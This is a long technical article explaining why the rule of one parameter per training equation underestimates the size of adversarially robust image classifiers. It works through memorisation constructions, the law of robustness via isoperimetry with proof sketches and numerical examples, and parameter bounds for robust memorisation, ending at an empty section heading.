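# Why counting training equations underestimates the parameters a robust image classifier needs

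## The rule of one parameter per training equation

An image classifier is a program that takes an image's pixel values and returns a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long formulas containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps until the formula correctly labels a collection of example images. A classifier is robust if its label stays right when someone alters the image slightly, even if they choose the change to cause a mistake. Nobody knows exactly how many parameters a robust classifier needs. An old rule of thumb, the counting rule, is that just fitting the training images takes about as many parameters as there are equations in the training problem.

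The full ImageNet collection, a standard set of photographs for testing image classifiers, contains about 1.4 × 10^7 images, so the counting rule gives an estimate of about 10^7 parameters. The robustly trained ImageNet models of 2021 had more, between 10^8 and 10^9. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, corrected the rule for smoothness and estimated 10^10 to 10^11. They called the calculation highly speculative, since it combines a theorem about smooth functions with several guesses about ImageNet.

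### Equations and unknowns

A training example consists of an input x_i, the list of an image's pixel values, and a numerical label y_i. The network computes a function f, and it fits the example if f(x_i) = y_i. The image and label are given, so the unknowns in this equation are the parameters of f. Training on n examples therefore means solving n equations in p unknowns, where p is the number of parameters. A model that solves all of them interpolates the data. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) describes training this way.

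A straight line, f(x) = ax + b, has two parameters. Suppose the training points are (1, 3) and (2, 5). The equations are a + b = 3 and 2a + b = 5, and their only solution is a = 2, b = 1. If we add a third point, (3, 4), no choice of a and b fits all three, because the line through the first two has height 7 at x = 3. With a third parameter, f(x) = cx² + ax + b fits all three points, and the only solution is c = −1.5, a = 6.5, b = −2. With a fourth parameter, for an x³ term, there are infinitely many solutions, because we can add any multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which is zero at all three points. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) still counts this way. It treats N data points as at most N constraints on K parameters, which leaves at least K − N directions in which the parameters can move without changing the fit.

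Bubeck and Sellke state that n equations "generically" require only n unknowns. "Generically" excludes special arrangements of the data that an arbitrarily small change would remove. For example, a line y = ax + b through (1, 3) and (1, 5) would need a + b to equal both 3 and 5, which is impossible. If the second point moves to x = 1.001, a line fits both points, but its slope is 2,000. The counting rule does not take this steepness into account.

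A neural network's training equations are nonlinear, so having as many parameters as equations does not guarantee a solution. For example, fitting f(x) = w²x to the single point (1, −1) gives one equation, w² = −1, in one unknown, but no real w satisfies it, even after a small change to the label. In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) studied networks with smooth activation functions (the simple nonlinear steps between layers) and more parameters, p, than data points, n. Cooper proved that, after an arbitrarily small change to the labels if necessary, each equation removes one dimension from the parameter space, so the exact solutions, if any exist, form a smooth surface of dimension p − n. To show that solutions exist, Cooper also assumed that the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are data points.

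### How few parameters a network can use

For many architectures, explicit constructions show that about one parameter per training equation is enough. Eric Baum showed in 1988 that a network with one hidden layer of threshold units can fit any two-class labelling of n points with about n + d parameters, where d is the input dimension (the number of values that describe one input). A threshold unit switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a cutoff. *Memorization With Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Genzel, 2023) summarises the result, which requires the points to be in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. About n/d units are enough, and each has about d weights, so the total is roughly n.

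*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gave a construction with 2n + d parameters that fits any numerical labels on n training images, provided the images are distinct. A weighted sum of the pixel values, with d weights, places each image at a different point on a line. Each of n hidden units has a cutoff just before a different image, and its output is zero to the left of the cutoff and rises to the right. The network's output is a weighted sum of these units. Only the first unit is active at the leftmost image, so its output weight can be set to produce the first label. Two units are active at the next image, and the second unit's weight makes up the remaining difference. The other output weights are set the same way, one image at a time from left to right.

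The total is 2n + d only if shared weights are counted once, because all n units apply the same d weights to the image. If each unit stored its own copy, the total would be (d + 2)n. For 1.28 million images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, d is 150,528, so the same function has 2.7 million parameters by the first count and about 190 billion by the second.

Adding a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number of units but reduces the number of weights much less. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) shows that two hidden layers of about 2√n units each can fit any n points. The connections between those layers number 2√n × 2√n = 4n, so the parameter count is still of order n. The paper describes n weights as the commonly expected minimum.

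That expectation was wrong for many datasets. Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* that about n^(2/3) parameters are enough if the inputs are not too close together. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) reduced this to about √n in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, ignoring logarithmic factors and the d weights needed to read the input. Their network also places the images on a line, but then divides them into about √n groups. For each group it stores two very long integers, one whose binary digits encode the rounded positions of all the images in the group and one whose binary digits encode their labels. A deep stack of narrow layers reads the digits a few at a time until it reaches the entry for the given image.

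The construction uses fewer parameters, but each must be stored more precisely. Each weight needs about √n binary digits, so √n weights hold about n digits in total, and Vardi and colleagues proved that no construction with so few parameters can avoid this. For 1.4 × 10^7 images, that is about 3,700 digits per weight, whereas ordinary training uses 16 or 32. The construction also requires labels from a finite list. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, collect the cases in which the number of parameters needed returns to order n, which occur when labels can be any real numbers or inputs can lie exponentially close together. The counting rule is therefore not a strict minimum for classification, although it is not far from one when weights have ordinary precision.

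Having one parameter per training equation also does not guarantee that a network will fit its training data, because a solution can exist without the training procedure finding it. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how many images networks could fit under realistic training. They trained a network on a small sample, then enlarged the sample until the network could no longer label every training image correctly. They checked that each run had reached a minimum of the training error, so that stopping too early could not explain a failure. With random labels, the networks fitted significantly fewer images than they had parameters, though the number grew in proportion to the parameter count. With the true labels, convolutional networks (which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image) fitted more images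 than they had parameters. True labels follow patterns in the images, so once a network has captured a pattern, it can satisfy many of the equations with few additional parameters.

Older advice on network size also counts training equations, but uses the count to limit the number of weights. *An introduction to artificial neural networks*, which takes its examples from astronomy, recommends having more equations than unknown weights so that the data determine the weights. A network with 91 weights should then have at least 91 training examples. *Modeling the 3D Milky Way using Machine Learning (2020)* cites as widely used a stricter rule that each class should have ten times as many examples as the network has weights. ImageNet-1K, the ImageNet subset on which most published models train, has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, or about 1,300 per class, so the stricter rule would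 limit a network trained on it to about 130 weights.

This advice concerns accuracy on new data, whereas the counting rule concerns only whether an exact fit exists. Statisticians worried that a model with enough freedom to fit everything would also fit the accidents of the sample. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found this worry justified at one particular model size. They trained models on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The model that met the counting rule exactly, with just enough parameters to fit every training image, was useless on new digits and did worse than every other size they tested. Larger models, which also fit every training image, did better than any model too small to do so.

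### One equation per image, or one per image and class

Applying the rule also requires deciding what counts as an equation. A classifier with K classes usually outputs K scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. If the network must output exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other, each image contributes K equations instead of one. For ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, this raises the count from 1.28 million to 1.28 billion.

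Bubeck and Sellke work with a single numerical output and count one equation per image. Belkin and colleagues count one equation per image for each class, and on that basis suggest that ImageNet may require about 10^9 parameters for interpolation. They had some evidence for the larger count. When they trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits, using squared error on all ten outputs, the interpolation threshold appeared at about 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units.

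Squared error penalises every departure from the list of ones and zeros, but correct classification only requires the right score to exceed the other K − 1. Scores of 7 and 3 work as well as 1 and 0. These conditions are inequalities, which, unlike equations, do not lower the dimension of the set of solutions. For example, w = 2 leaves a single point on a line, while w > 2 leaves half the line. A thousand inequalities per image can be hard to satisfy together, but they do not remove a thousand degrees of freedom from the parameters.

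Even someone who insists on exact ones and zeros can avoid most of the K equations per image, because only K different lists of ones and zeros occur. Yun and colleagues used this fact. They gave each class one number, fitted that number for every image, and added a layer that converts it into the full list. For a million images in a thousand classes, three hidden layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units are enough. With 150,528 input values, the network has about 317 million weights, of which 301 million connect the input to the first layer.

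Training results also favour counting one equation per image for a classifier. Zhang and colleagues gave the ImageNet-1K training images random labels and trained Inception V3, a network with roughly 25 million parameters, to 95.2 per cent accuracy on them without retuning the training settings. The labels had no pattern to exploit, and the network had about 20 parameters per image, or one for every 50 of the 1.28 billion equations. Belkin also points out that the error under cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, reaches zero only as the scores grow without limit. Training a classifier this way therefore does not aim at a finite solution of the equations, and the larger count belongs to models that must match every output value.

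### Two curves through the same points

Neither count covers inputs near the training images, which is where robustness fails. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, typically in a way a person would overlook, so that the classifier mislabels it. The perturbation radius is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a specified norm. Two common norms are the Euclidean length of the change over all pixel values and the largest change to any single value.

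The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step, it searches within the perturbation radius for an altered image that raises the model's error, then updates the parameters using that image and its original label. Success is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test images the model still classifies correctly under attack within the radius. Nobody can try every possible alteration, so the measured figure depends on how good the attack was.

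Theoretical work more often uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs. For a function of one variable, it is the steepest slope. The earlier three-point example shows how little the training equations restrict it. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the quadratic −1.5x² + 6.5x − 2 is never steeper than 3.5. Adding 100(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) leaves the values at the three points unchanged, so the training error is still zero, but the steepest slope there becomes 203.5 and the value at x = 1.5 rises from about 4.4 to about 41.9.

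A small Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee against attack. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity (2024)* states that a Euclidean perturbation cannot change the prediction if √2 times the Lipschitz constant times the perturbation radius is smaller than the gap between the top two scores. With a constant of 5, a radius of 0.1 and a gap of 1, the product is about 0.71, so the label cannot change. Raising the constant to 50 increases the product to about 7.1, and the guarantee no longer applies. An attack still may not exist, because the steep part of the function may lie far from any real image.

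A model with more parameters can fit the same data more smoothly, because each extra parameter enlarges the set of functions that pass through the points. Belkin and colleagues drew two functions through the same 10 points, both made of straight pieces, one with 40 adjustable coefficients and the other with 4,000. In each case they took the solution with the smallest coefficients, a rough stand-in for smoothness. The scaled size of the coefficients was about 695 for the smaller model and 159 for the larger, whose curve is visibly smoother. The smaller model produced the more jagged curve even though it had four times as many coefficients as the counting rule requires for 10 points. The rule covers whether a curve through the points exists, but not how far the curve swings between them.

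## Why a smooth fit needs many parameters per training image

How smooth a fitted function can be depends on how many parameters the model has. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* that if a network with one hidden layer of k units fits n random labels, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(n/k). Baum's construction fits the labels with about n/d units, which makes this lower bound of order √d. Reducing it to order 1 would take about n units, one per training example. Since each unit has about d weights, this would raise the parameter count from about n to about nd.

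Bubeck and Sellke proved the same trade-off for a much wider range of models, including deep networks, and called it the universal law of robustness. Their theorem requires bounded weights, which the conjecture did not. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, has since proved the original conjecture for ReLU networks, up to one logarithmic factor. The ReLU is the most common kind of hidden unit, and its output is zero below a cutoff and rises in a straight line above it.

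### The law of robustness

Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy training examples more closely than the noise should allow. Then the function it computes must be steep somewhere, with a Lipschitz constant of order at least √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors. In symbols, with high probability over the draw of the training data, every function f that the model can compute satisfies

(1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² ≤ σ² − ε  ⟹  Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) √(nd/p), up to constants and logarithms.

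The left-hand side is the training error, the average squared difference between the function's output and the label, with labels between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the part of the label variation that can't be predicted from the input. If a coin flip decides whether each label is −1 or 1, the best prediction for every image is 0, which has an average squared error of 1, so σ² = 1. ε is the amount by which the training error falls below the noise level. Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f, using Euclidean distance between inputs.

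The theorem requires a noise level above zero, inputs drawn from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, and bounded parameters that affect the output smoothly. It holds however the model is trained, because it covers every setting of the parameters at once.

A Lipschitz constant also depends on the units of the input. Doubling every pixel value doubles all the distances and halves the slope. The theorem assumes inputs scaled to a typical length of about 1, like points on a sphere of radius 1. In high dimensions, two random points on that sphere are nearly at right angles, so they are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. A function that equals 1 at one of them and −1 at the other has an average slope of about 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 along the line between them. The smoothest possible fit to mixed labels therefore has a Lipschitz constant of order 1, and setting √(nd/p) to 1 gives p = nd, which is d times the counting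 rule's figure.

### Smooth functions barely vary in high dimensions

Isoperimetry is where the dimension comes in. A distribution of inputs satisfies it with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P(|f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

Here x is a random input and E[f] is the average of f over all inputs. The inequality limits how often f can differ from its average by t or more. The limit tightens exponentially as d grows and loosens as f gets steeper.

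The sphere shows why something like this should hold. The first coordinate, f(x) = x_1, has Lipschitz constant 1 and runs from −1 at one pole to 1 at the other. But the squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size. In 100 dimensions that is 0.1, and in 10,000 dimensions it is 0.01. So nearly all of the sphere lies close to the equator, whichever point we choose as the pole.

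For a general smooth function, the argument uses the fact about areas that gives the property its name. Among all regions that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere gains the least area when we widen the region by a given distance. Yet in 100 dimensions, widening a hemisphere by 0.3 covers all but about one point in a thousand. For any function f with Lipschitz constant 1, the region where f is at or below its median covers at least half the sphere, so at least 99.9 per cent of the sphere lies within 0.3 of that region. At all those points, f is at most 0.3 above its median. The same argument, applied to the region where f is at or above its median, limits how often f falls far below it.

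For a Gaussian distribution scaled to length 1, c = 1. In 100 dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L = 1 then differs from its average by 0.5 or more with probability below one in 100,000, and by 1 or more with probability below 10^−21. If L = 10, the same formula gives an upper bound of 1.2 on the probability of a difference of 1 or more, which is no restriction because probabilities never exceed 1. According to Von Berg and colleagues (2026) in *The Price of Robustness*, isoperimetry is more restrictive than the standard inequality for bounded quantities, which ignores smoothness, only when L is below √(d/c), which is 10 in this case.

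Uniform distributions on cubes also satisfy isoperimetry, as do spheres and Gaussians, and the theorem covers mixtures of a limited number of such distributions. For general bounded data, without assuming isoperimetry, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves only a bound of √(n/p), which lacks the factor d.

### From one function to every setting of the parameters

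Earlier attempts at a proof relied on measuring how large the whole set of networks is. Bubeck and Sellke started with a single function, chosen before the data is drawn, and worked out how likely it is to fit that data by chance.

Suppose the labels are coin flips, −1 or 1, and the function f has Lipschitz constant L. If the average of f is zero or below, then f can equal 1 only at inputs where it differs from its average by at least 1. By isoperimetry, this happens at a random input with probability at most 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)). If the average is above zero, the same bound holds for the label −1. So f rarely outputs one of the two labels, but about half of the n training examples carry that label, and f must output it on all of them to fit the data. The examples are independent, so the probabilities multiply. Ignoring constants, the chance that f fits all n points is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

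The coin flips could leave few examples with the hard label, but the proof only needs a fixed fraction of the examples to have it. *Paper Analysis* (2023), a blog post that walks through the argument, requires only n/13 examples of each label, which changes the exponent from nd/L² to nd/(26L²). The chance that either label gets fewer is tiny, and we count it only once, however many functions we consider.

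Training does not pick its function in advance, of course. It looks at the data and then searches for a function that fits. To allow for this, suppose the model can compute N different functions, all with Lipschitz constant at most L. The probability that at least one of them fits is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

N exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²).

The probability of a fit is close to zero unless log N is at least about nd/L². With n = 60,000 examples, d = 100 dimensions and L = 1, nd/L² is 6 million, so the model would need around e^6,000,000 functions, a number with 2.6 million digits, for a fit to become likely.

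A model with real-valued parameters can compute infinitely many functions, so the sum can't be applied to it directly. The proof instead uses a finite grid of parameter settings. Suppose each parameter lies in a range of width W, and moving the parameters by a distance h changes the output by at most Jh at any input. If the grid is fine enough, with spacing proportional to ε/J, every function of the model lies within a small fraction of ε of some function on the grid. If the original function fits closely, its neighbour on the grid then fits only slightly less closely. Two functions with nearly equal values can still have very different slopes, so the proof takes grid points only from parameter settings whose functions have Lipschitz constant at most L.

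Each parameter needs a number of grid values proportional to WJ/ε. With p parameters, N is at most that number raised to the power p, so log N is at most p times the logarithm of that number. Computers already limit parameters to a finite grid. A 32-bit parameter has at most 2^32 values, so p of them allow at most 2^(32p) functions, and log N is at most about 22p.

A fit is unlikely unless log N ≥ nd/L². Since log N is about p, L must be at least about √(nd/p), or equivalently, p must be at least about nd/L². The law of robustness therefore requires about d/L² parameters per training example, rather than the one required by the counting rule, because a smooth function has only about an exp(−d/L²) chance of matching a random label before its parameters are fitted.

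The same calculation shows that the law still applies to the networks of Vardi and colleagues, which fit n labels with about √n parameters. Those parameters hold about n bits in total, which allows about 2^n settings, so log N is again of order n. The networks' Lipschitz constant is therefore at least of order √d, as for a model with n parameters of ordinary precision. The number of distinguishable functions limits how smooth the fit can be, and p is a good measure of that number only if each parameter holds a moderate number of bits.

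The law also applies to pruning, which deletes most of a trained network's weights. If only s of the p weights are nonzero, there are at most p^s ways to choose which ones, so the choice adds at most s log p to log N. Bubeck and Sellke concluded that training a large network and then compressing it into a small one improves the small network's trade-off by at most a factor logarithmic in the large network's size.

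### A worked example

For n = 60,000 training examples in d = 100 dimensions with random binary labels, nd is 6 million. The table gives √(nd/p) for three model sizes. It omits all constants and logarithms, so the figures show orders of magnitude and how they change with p. For 32-digit parameters, the logarithmic factor is 22, which alone would divide each minimum by 4.7.

| Parameters p | Parameters per training example | Minimum order of L | Distance 1/L |
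|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 (n) | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 600,000 (10n) | 10 | about 3.2 | about 0.32 |
| 6,000,000 (100n, or nd) | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows what the slopes mean for attacks. A function that equals 1 at a training point and has Lipschitz constant L stays positive within a distance 1/L of that point, so no smaller perturbation can change its sign. For a model of the size the counting rule recommends, this guaranteed distance is at most about 0.1, while typical training points are 1.41 apart. The limit grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so doubling it takes four times as many. Above 6 million parameters, the formula gives slopes below 1 and adds no information, because any function that takes both labels has a slope of order 1 anyway.

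Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj looked for this pattern in trained networks. They drew Gaussian inputs with random labels, trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units until they had memorised the labels, and recorded the largest slope among 1,000 fresh random inputs. When they varied n from 100 to 2,000 and the number of units k from about 10 to about n, the largest slope rose linearly with √(n/k). They then fixed n at 10,000 and varied d from 10 to 5,000. The largest slope stayed roughly constant in networks with n hidden units, but grew in proportion to √d in networks with only 10n/d units. A sample of 1,000 inputs can easily miss the steepest point, so these measurements underestimate the Lipschitz constants, but they suggest that ordinary training produces networks that follow the formula, at least on synthetic data.

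### Fits that are only approximate

The full proof covers the more common cases, in which the model doesn't reproduce every label exactly or the labels aren't coin flips. It splits each label into signal and noise, y_i = g(x_i) + z_i, where the signal g(x) is the average label for input x and the noise z_i is what remains. The noise averages zero at every input and its average square is σ², so a model that computed g exactly would have a training error of about σ².

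To do better than that, a model has to learn some of the noise. The gap between output and label is f(x_i) − y_i = (f(x_i) − g(x_i)) − z_i. Squaring it and averaging over the training set gives

training error = average of (f − g)² − 2 × average of z(f − g) + average of z².

The first term cannot be negative, and the last is close to σ². If the training error is at most σ² − ε, the middle term must therefore lower the total by at least about ε, so the average of z(f − g) is at least about ε/2. Since g does not depend on the noise in this sample, the average of zg is close to zero. The average of z_i f(x_i) over the training set is then at least about ε/2, which means the output of f is correlated with the noise.

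Isoperimetry makes this correlation improbable for a smooth function chosen in advance. The average value of f contributes almost nothing to it, because the noise nearly cancels over the sample. Around that average, f typically varies by about L/√d. Multiplying this variation by noise of size σ and averaging over n independent examples gives a quantity with mean zero and typical size σL/√(nd). In the worked example with L = 1 and coin-flip labels, this is about 0.0004, while an exact fit needs a correlation of 0.5, more than 1,000 times as much.

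In general, the required correlation is about ε√(nd)/(σL) times the typical size. The probability of reaching it falls exponentially in the square of that ratio, so the exponent nd/L² from the coin-flip argument becomes ε²nd/(σ²L²). The finite-list and grid steps are unchanged, and solving for L gives (ε/σ)√(nd/p), the form in the theorem. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves the result again along these lines, with every constant explicit and ε in place of ε/σ.

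The factor ε/σ can lower the parameter requirement considerably. Suppose each image's correct label is −1 or 1, but 10 per cent of the labels have been flipped at random. The average label for an image is then −0.8 or 0.8, and the noise level σ² is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A model that fits every label, including the flipped ones, has zero training error, so ε = 0.36 and ε/σ = 0.6. For L = 1 in the worked example, the requirement p ≥ (ε/σ)²nd/L² falls from 6 million parameters to 2.16 million. For a model with a training error of 0.27, ε = 0.09 and ε/σ = 0.15, and the requirement falls to 135,000. At a training error of 0.36 or more, the theorem sets no minimum, so a model can be both small and smooth if it doesn't fit the noise.

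### A smooth function that stores the training set

So far the argument shows only that fewer than about nd parameters are not enough for a smooth fit. Bubeck and Sellke also gave a construction that succeeds with n(d + 1). It places a bump at every training point:

f(x) = Σ y_i g(‖x − x_i‖),

where ‖x − x_i‖ is the distance from x to the i-th training point, and g (now the shape of the bump) equals 1 at distance zero and falls smoothly to zero at distance 1. If all the training points are at least 1 apart, only the i-th bump is nonzero at x_i, so f(x_i) = y_i. Each bump needs d numbers for its centre and one for its label. These n(d + 1) parameters are simply a copy of the training set.

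The function is smooth because random points in high dimensions lie far apart. Among 60,000 random points on a sphere in 100 dimensions, even the closest two are almost certainly more than 0.8 apart. If each point has a cone-shaped bump that falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.4, no two bumps overlap and the slope never exceeds 1/0.4 = 2.5. The function has 60,000 × 101 = 6.06 million parameters, nearly the same as the count in the bottom row of the table.

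Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* attributes the high parameter requirement to the separation between random points on a sphere, and describes almost all of them as a full diameter apart. The typical distance is √2 times the radius, rather than twice the radius. More importantly, separation makes a smooth fit possible. The requirement comes from isoperimetry, which makes a smooth function very unlikely to match random labels.

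Ordinary networks can produce bumps too. A hidden unit that computes 10 × ReLU(x_i·x − 0.9) is zero except in a small cap around x_i, and it rises to 1 at x_i. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj used one such unit per training point, each multiplied by its label, to build a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. Shmalo used two units per point and brought the constant below 5, provided that no two training points have an inner product larger than 1/8 in absolute value.

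Projecting the data before adding the bumps gives the rest of the trade-off. If we keep only 25 of the 100 coordinates, the squared distance between two random points falls to about a quarter, so a typical distance halves, from 1.41 to 0.71. The bumps have to be half as wide and are therefore twice as steep, but each centre now takes 25 numbers instead of 100. The fit uses a quarter of the parameters and has twice the slope, which matches √(nd/p). In general, keeping p/n coordinates gives a Lipschitz constant of order √(nd/p). The number of coordinates must stay above some multiple of log n, or some of the projected points come too close together. For 60,000 examples log n is about 11, so this construction does not reach the top row of the table. Between that limit and nd parameters, Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound has the right order, up to logarithmic factors.

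This holds for models in general, and particular architectures may do worse. For networks with one hidden layer and far fewer units than training points, nobody has shown that a Lipschitz constant of order √(n/k) is always achievable. The best general construction by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj gives n/k times a logarithm. If n/k = 16, the construction gives a slope of order 16, ignoring the logarithm, while the conjecture would allow a slope of order 4. Having nd parameters also doesn't guarantee that a model is smooth. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on random-feature models, which train only their last layer. These models stay non-robust at any size, by the measure of sensitivity used in that work.

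### Why the law holds for deep networks

The probability that a fixed smooth function fits the data does not depend on how the function is computed. A function with Lipschitz constant 1 is equally unlikely to match random labels whether it comes from a polynomial or a 100-layer network. The architecture matters only in the proof's count of functions on the grid, where it enters through J, the sensitivity of the output to the parameters.

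Depth raises J because each layer can magnify an error made before it. If we round a weight in the first layer, the second layer may stretch the resulting error, the third may stretch it again, and so on to the output. To keep the final error small, the grid spacing must shrink by the product of all these factors. For a network with D layers, Bubeck and Sellke bounded J by a quantity that grows like (WQp)^D, where W is the largest size a weight may have and Q is the largest number of places in which the network reuses one parameter. The number of grid values per parameter therefore grows exponentially with depth, but log N depends only on its logarithm, which grows in proportion to D. The result is

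Lip(f) ≥ √(nd/(Dp)), up to constants and logarithms.

This covers convolutional networks, where p counts each shared weight once, and networks with connections that skip layers. For a small fixed number of layers, depth changes only the constant. For a network with 50 layers, the bound on the slope falls by a factor of √50 ≈ 7, and the number of parameters needed for a given slope falls by a factor of 50.

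The factor D may only reflect a generous count of the grid, although the formula, taken literally, implies that a designer should put parameters into more layers instead of wider ones. Bubeck and Sellke also proved a version in which log B replaces D. B is the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector, with any factor below 1 counted as 1. If each of 50 layers can double a vector's length, B is 2^50 and log B is about 35, not much better than D itself. If each can stretch it by at most 10 per cent, B is at most about 117 and log B is less than 5. Many training methods limit these factors to keep training stable, and for such networks depth has little effect on the bound.

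To benefit substantially from depth, a network would need layers that could together stretch inputs enormously while the overall function stayed smooth. Bubeck and Sellke knew of no such network within the theorem's limits on weight size. Without those limits, a three-layer network can violate the law.

### The steepest slope and the average slope

The law applies only to a function's steepest slope, and no similar law holds for the average slope. In the worked example, the 60,000 bumps, each with a radius of 0.4, together cover less than one part in 10^36 of the sphere in 100 dimensions. The bump function is zero everywhere else, so its average slope is almost zero even though it fits every label.

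Making the bumps narrower and steeper reduces the average further, because their area shrinks much faster than their slope grows. Bubeck and Sellke noted that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small in the dimension, so a lower bound on the average would be almost useless. A model could therefore look very smooth on average over random inputs even when an attacker needs only a tiny step from a training image to change its output.

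The law also does not determine where a function is steepest. The bump function is steepest next to the training images, where a small perturbation does harm, but other functions may be steepest far from any real image. *Paper Analysis* makes a similar objection to measuring robustness by the Lipschitz constant over the whole input space.

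## How the count depends on what is meant by robust

The law of robustness measures robustness by a function's steepest slope anywhere in the input space. People who use an image classifier usually care only whether its labels stay the same when an image changes slightly. This requirement can cover only the training images or new images as well, and it can apply to every image or on average. The number of parameters needed depends heavily on these choices. About √n parameters are enough in the easiest case, fewer than the counting rule recommends, while the known minimum in the hardest case grows exponentially with the dimension.

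### A fixed radius around every training image

Suppose a classifier must output the right label at each training image and at every point within a distance μ of it. How hard this is depends on how close together the classes are. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, therefore define ρ as μ divided by half the smallest distance between two training images with different labels. If the closest such pair is 0.8 apart and μ is 0.1, ρ is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. At ρ = 1, the balls of radius μ around the two images touch, and no continuous function can give each ball its own label. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, ρ does not depend on the units. Doubling every pixel value doubles both distances and leaves ρ unchanged. Halving the first layer's weights then restores the original predictions with the same number of parameters.

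Kim and colleagues asked how many parameters a ReLU network needs if it must be able to do this for any dataset of n points in d dimensions. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the d weights that read the input, these numbers are enough:

- √n, for ρ up to 1/(5n√d);
- n d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2), for ρ from there up to 1/(5√d);
- n d² ρ⁴, for larger ρ.

They also proved that some datasets require at least

p ≥ (ρ² min(n, d) + 1) d + min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d) √n, up to constants.

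The table applies these formulas to the earlier example of 60,000 points in 100 dimensions, for which nd is 6 million. It includes the d input weights.

| Ratio ρ | Necessary, about | Sufficient, about |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 345 | 345 |
| 0.01 | 350 | 19,000 |
| 0.1 | 450 | 60,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,900 | 37.5 million |
| 0.9 | 8,800 | 390 million |

In the top row, robust memorisation needs no more parameters than plain memorisation, because the network can sort the images into cells before it looks up their labels. The first layer projects the images to about log n dimensions, which shrinks the distances between them by a factor of about √d but does not enlarge the balls. The next layers divide the projected space into a grid and give each cell a number. If every ball lies inside a single cell, all the points in a ball get the same number, and if no cell contains balls with different labels,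 that number determines the label. The construction of Vardi and colleagues, which fits n labels with √n parameters, then only has to match cell numbers to labels.

The threshold for ρ comes from the need to place the grid so that no cell boundary cuts a ball. Sliding the grid along one axis moves the boundaries, and a given ball is cut in about ρ√d of all positions. If these shares add up to less than 1 over all n balls, some position cuts none of them. This requires ρ to be below about 1/(n√d). In the example, where the closest pair is 0.8 apart, the radius would have to be about 10⁻⁷, at which robustness requires no extra parameters but is nearly worthless.

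The second row comes with a weaker guarantee. When the balls are too large to avoid every boundary, the network processes the images in groups and shifts the grid for each group. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't switch abruptly from one cell number to the next, and it makes errors in thin bands along the boundaries. Kim and colleagues measure the error as the share of each ball that the network misclassifies, and they can make this share as small as they like. But an attacker doesn't pick points at random and could search for the bands. Adding threshold units to the network removes the errors at the same parameter count. With ReLU units alone, an earlier construction from Egosi and colleagues (2025) gives the guarantee against every perturbation in this range with about n parameters.

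For larger ρ, a projection to log n dimensions would make the balls overlap, so the network must keep about ρ²d dimensions. Its layers then have about ρ²d units each, with about ρ⁴d² connections between two such layers.

A simple dataset shows why the first layer has to be this wide. The origin has one label, and the d points one unit along each axis have the other. The closest differently labelled points are 1 apart, so each ball has radius ρ/2. A first layer with m units computes m weighted sums of the input. These sums don't change when the input moves in any direction within a (d − m)-dimensional subspace. At least one of the d axis points lies within √(m/d) of that subspace. If ρ is larger than √(m/d), the ball around that point and the ball around the origin contain inputs, one in each, that produce identical sums. The later layers therefore give both inputs the same label, although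 they need different ones. So m must be at least ρ²d, and with d weights per unit the first layer has at least ρ²d² weights.

Part of the very wide gap between the last two columns at ρ = 0.5 comes from how the parameters are counted. Kim and colleagues count every entry in the weight matrices, including zeros. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) counts only the nonzero weights, and proves that about nd of them are enough whenever ρ is below 0.5 and the distance between the classes does not shrink as the dataset grows. In the example, that is 6 million, which is also what the law of robustness gives for a Lipschitz constant of order 1.

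Nobody has shown that nd parameters are necessary at such a radius. The law of robustness does not imply it, because a function can be flat inside every ball and steep only in the gaps between the balls.

### An nd bound for balls that almost touch

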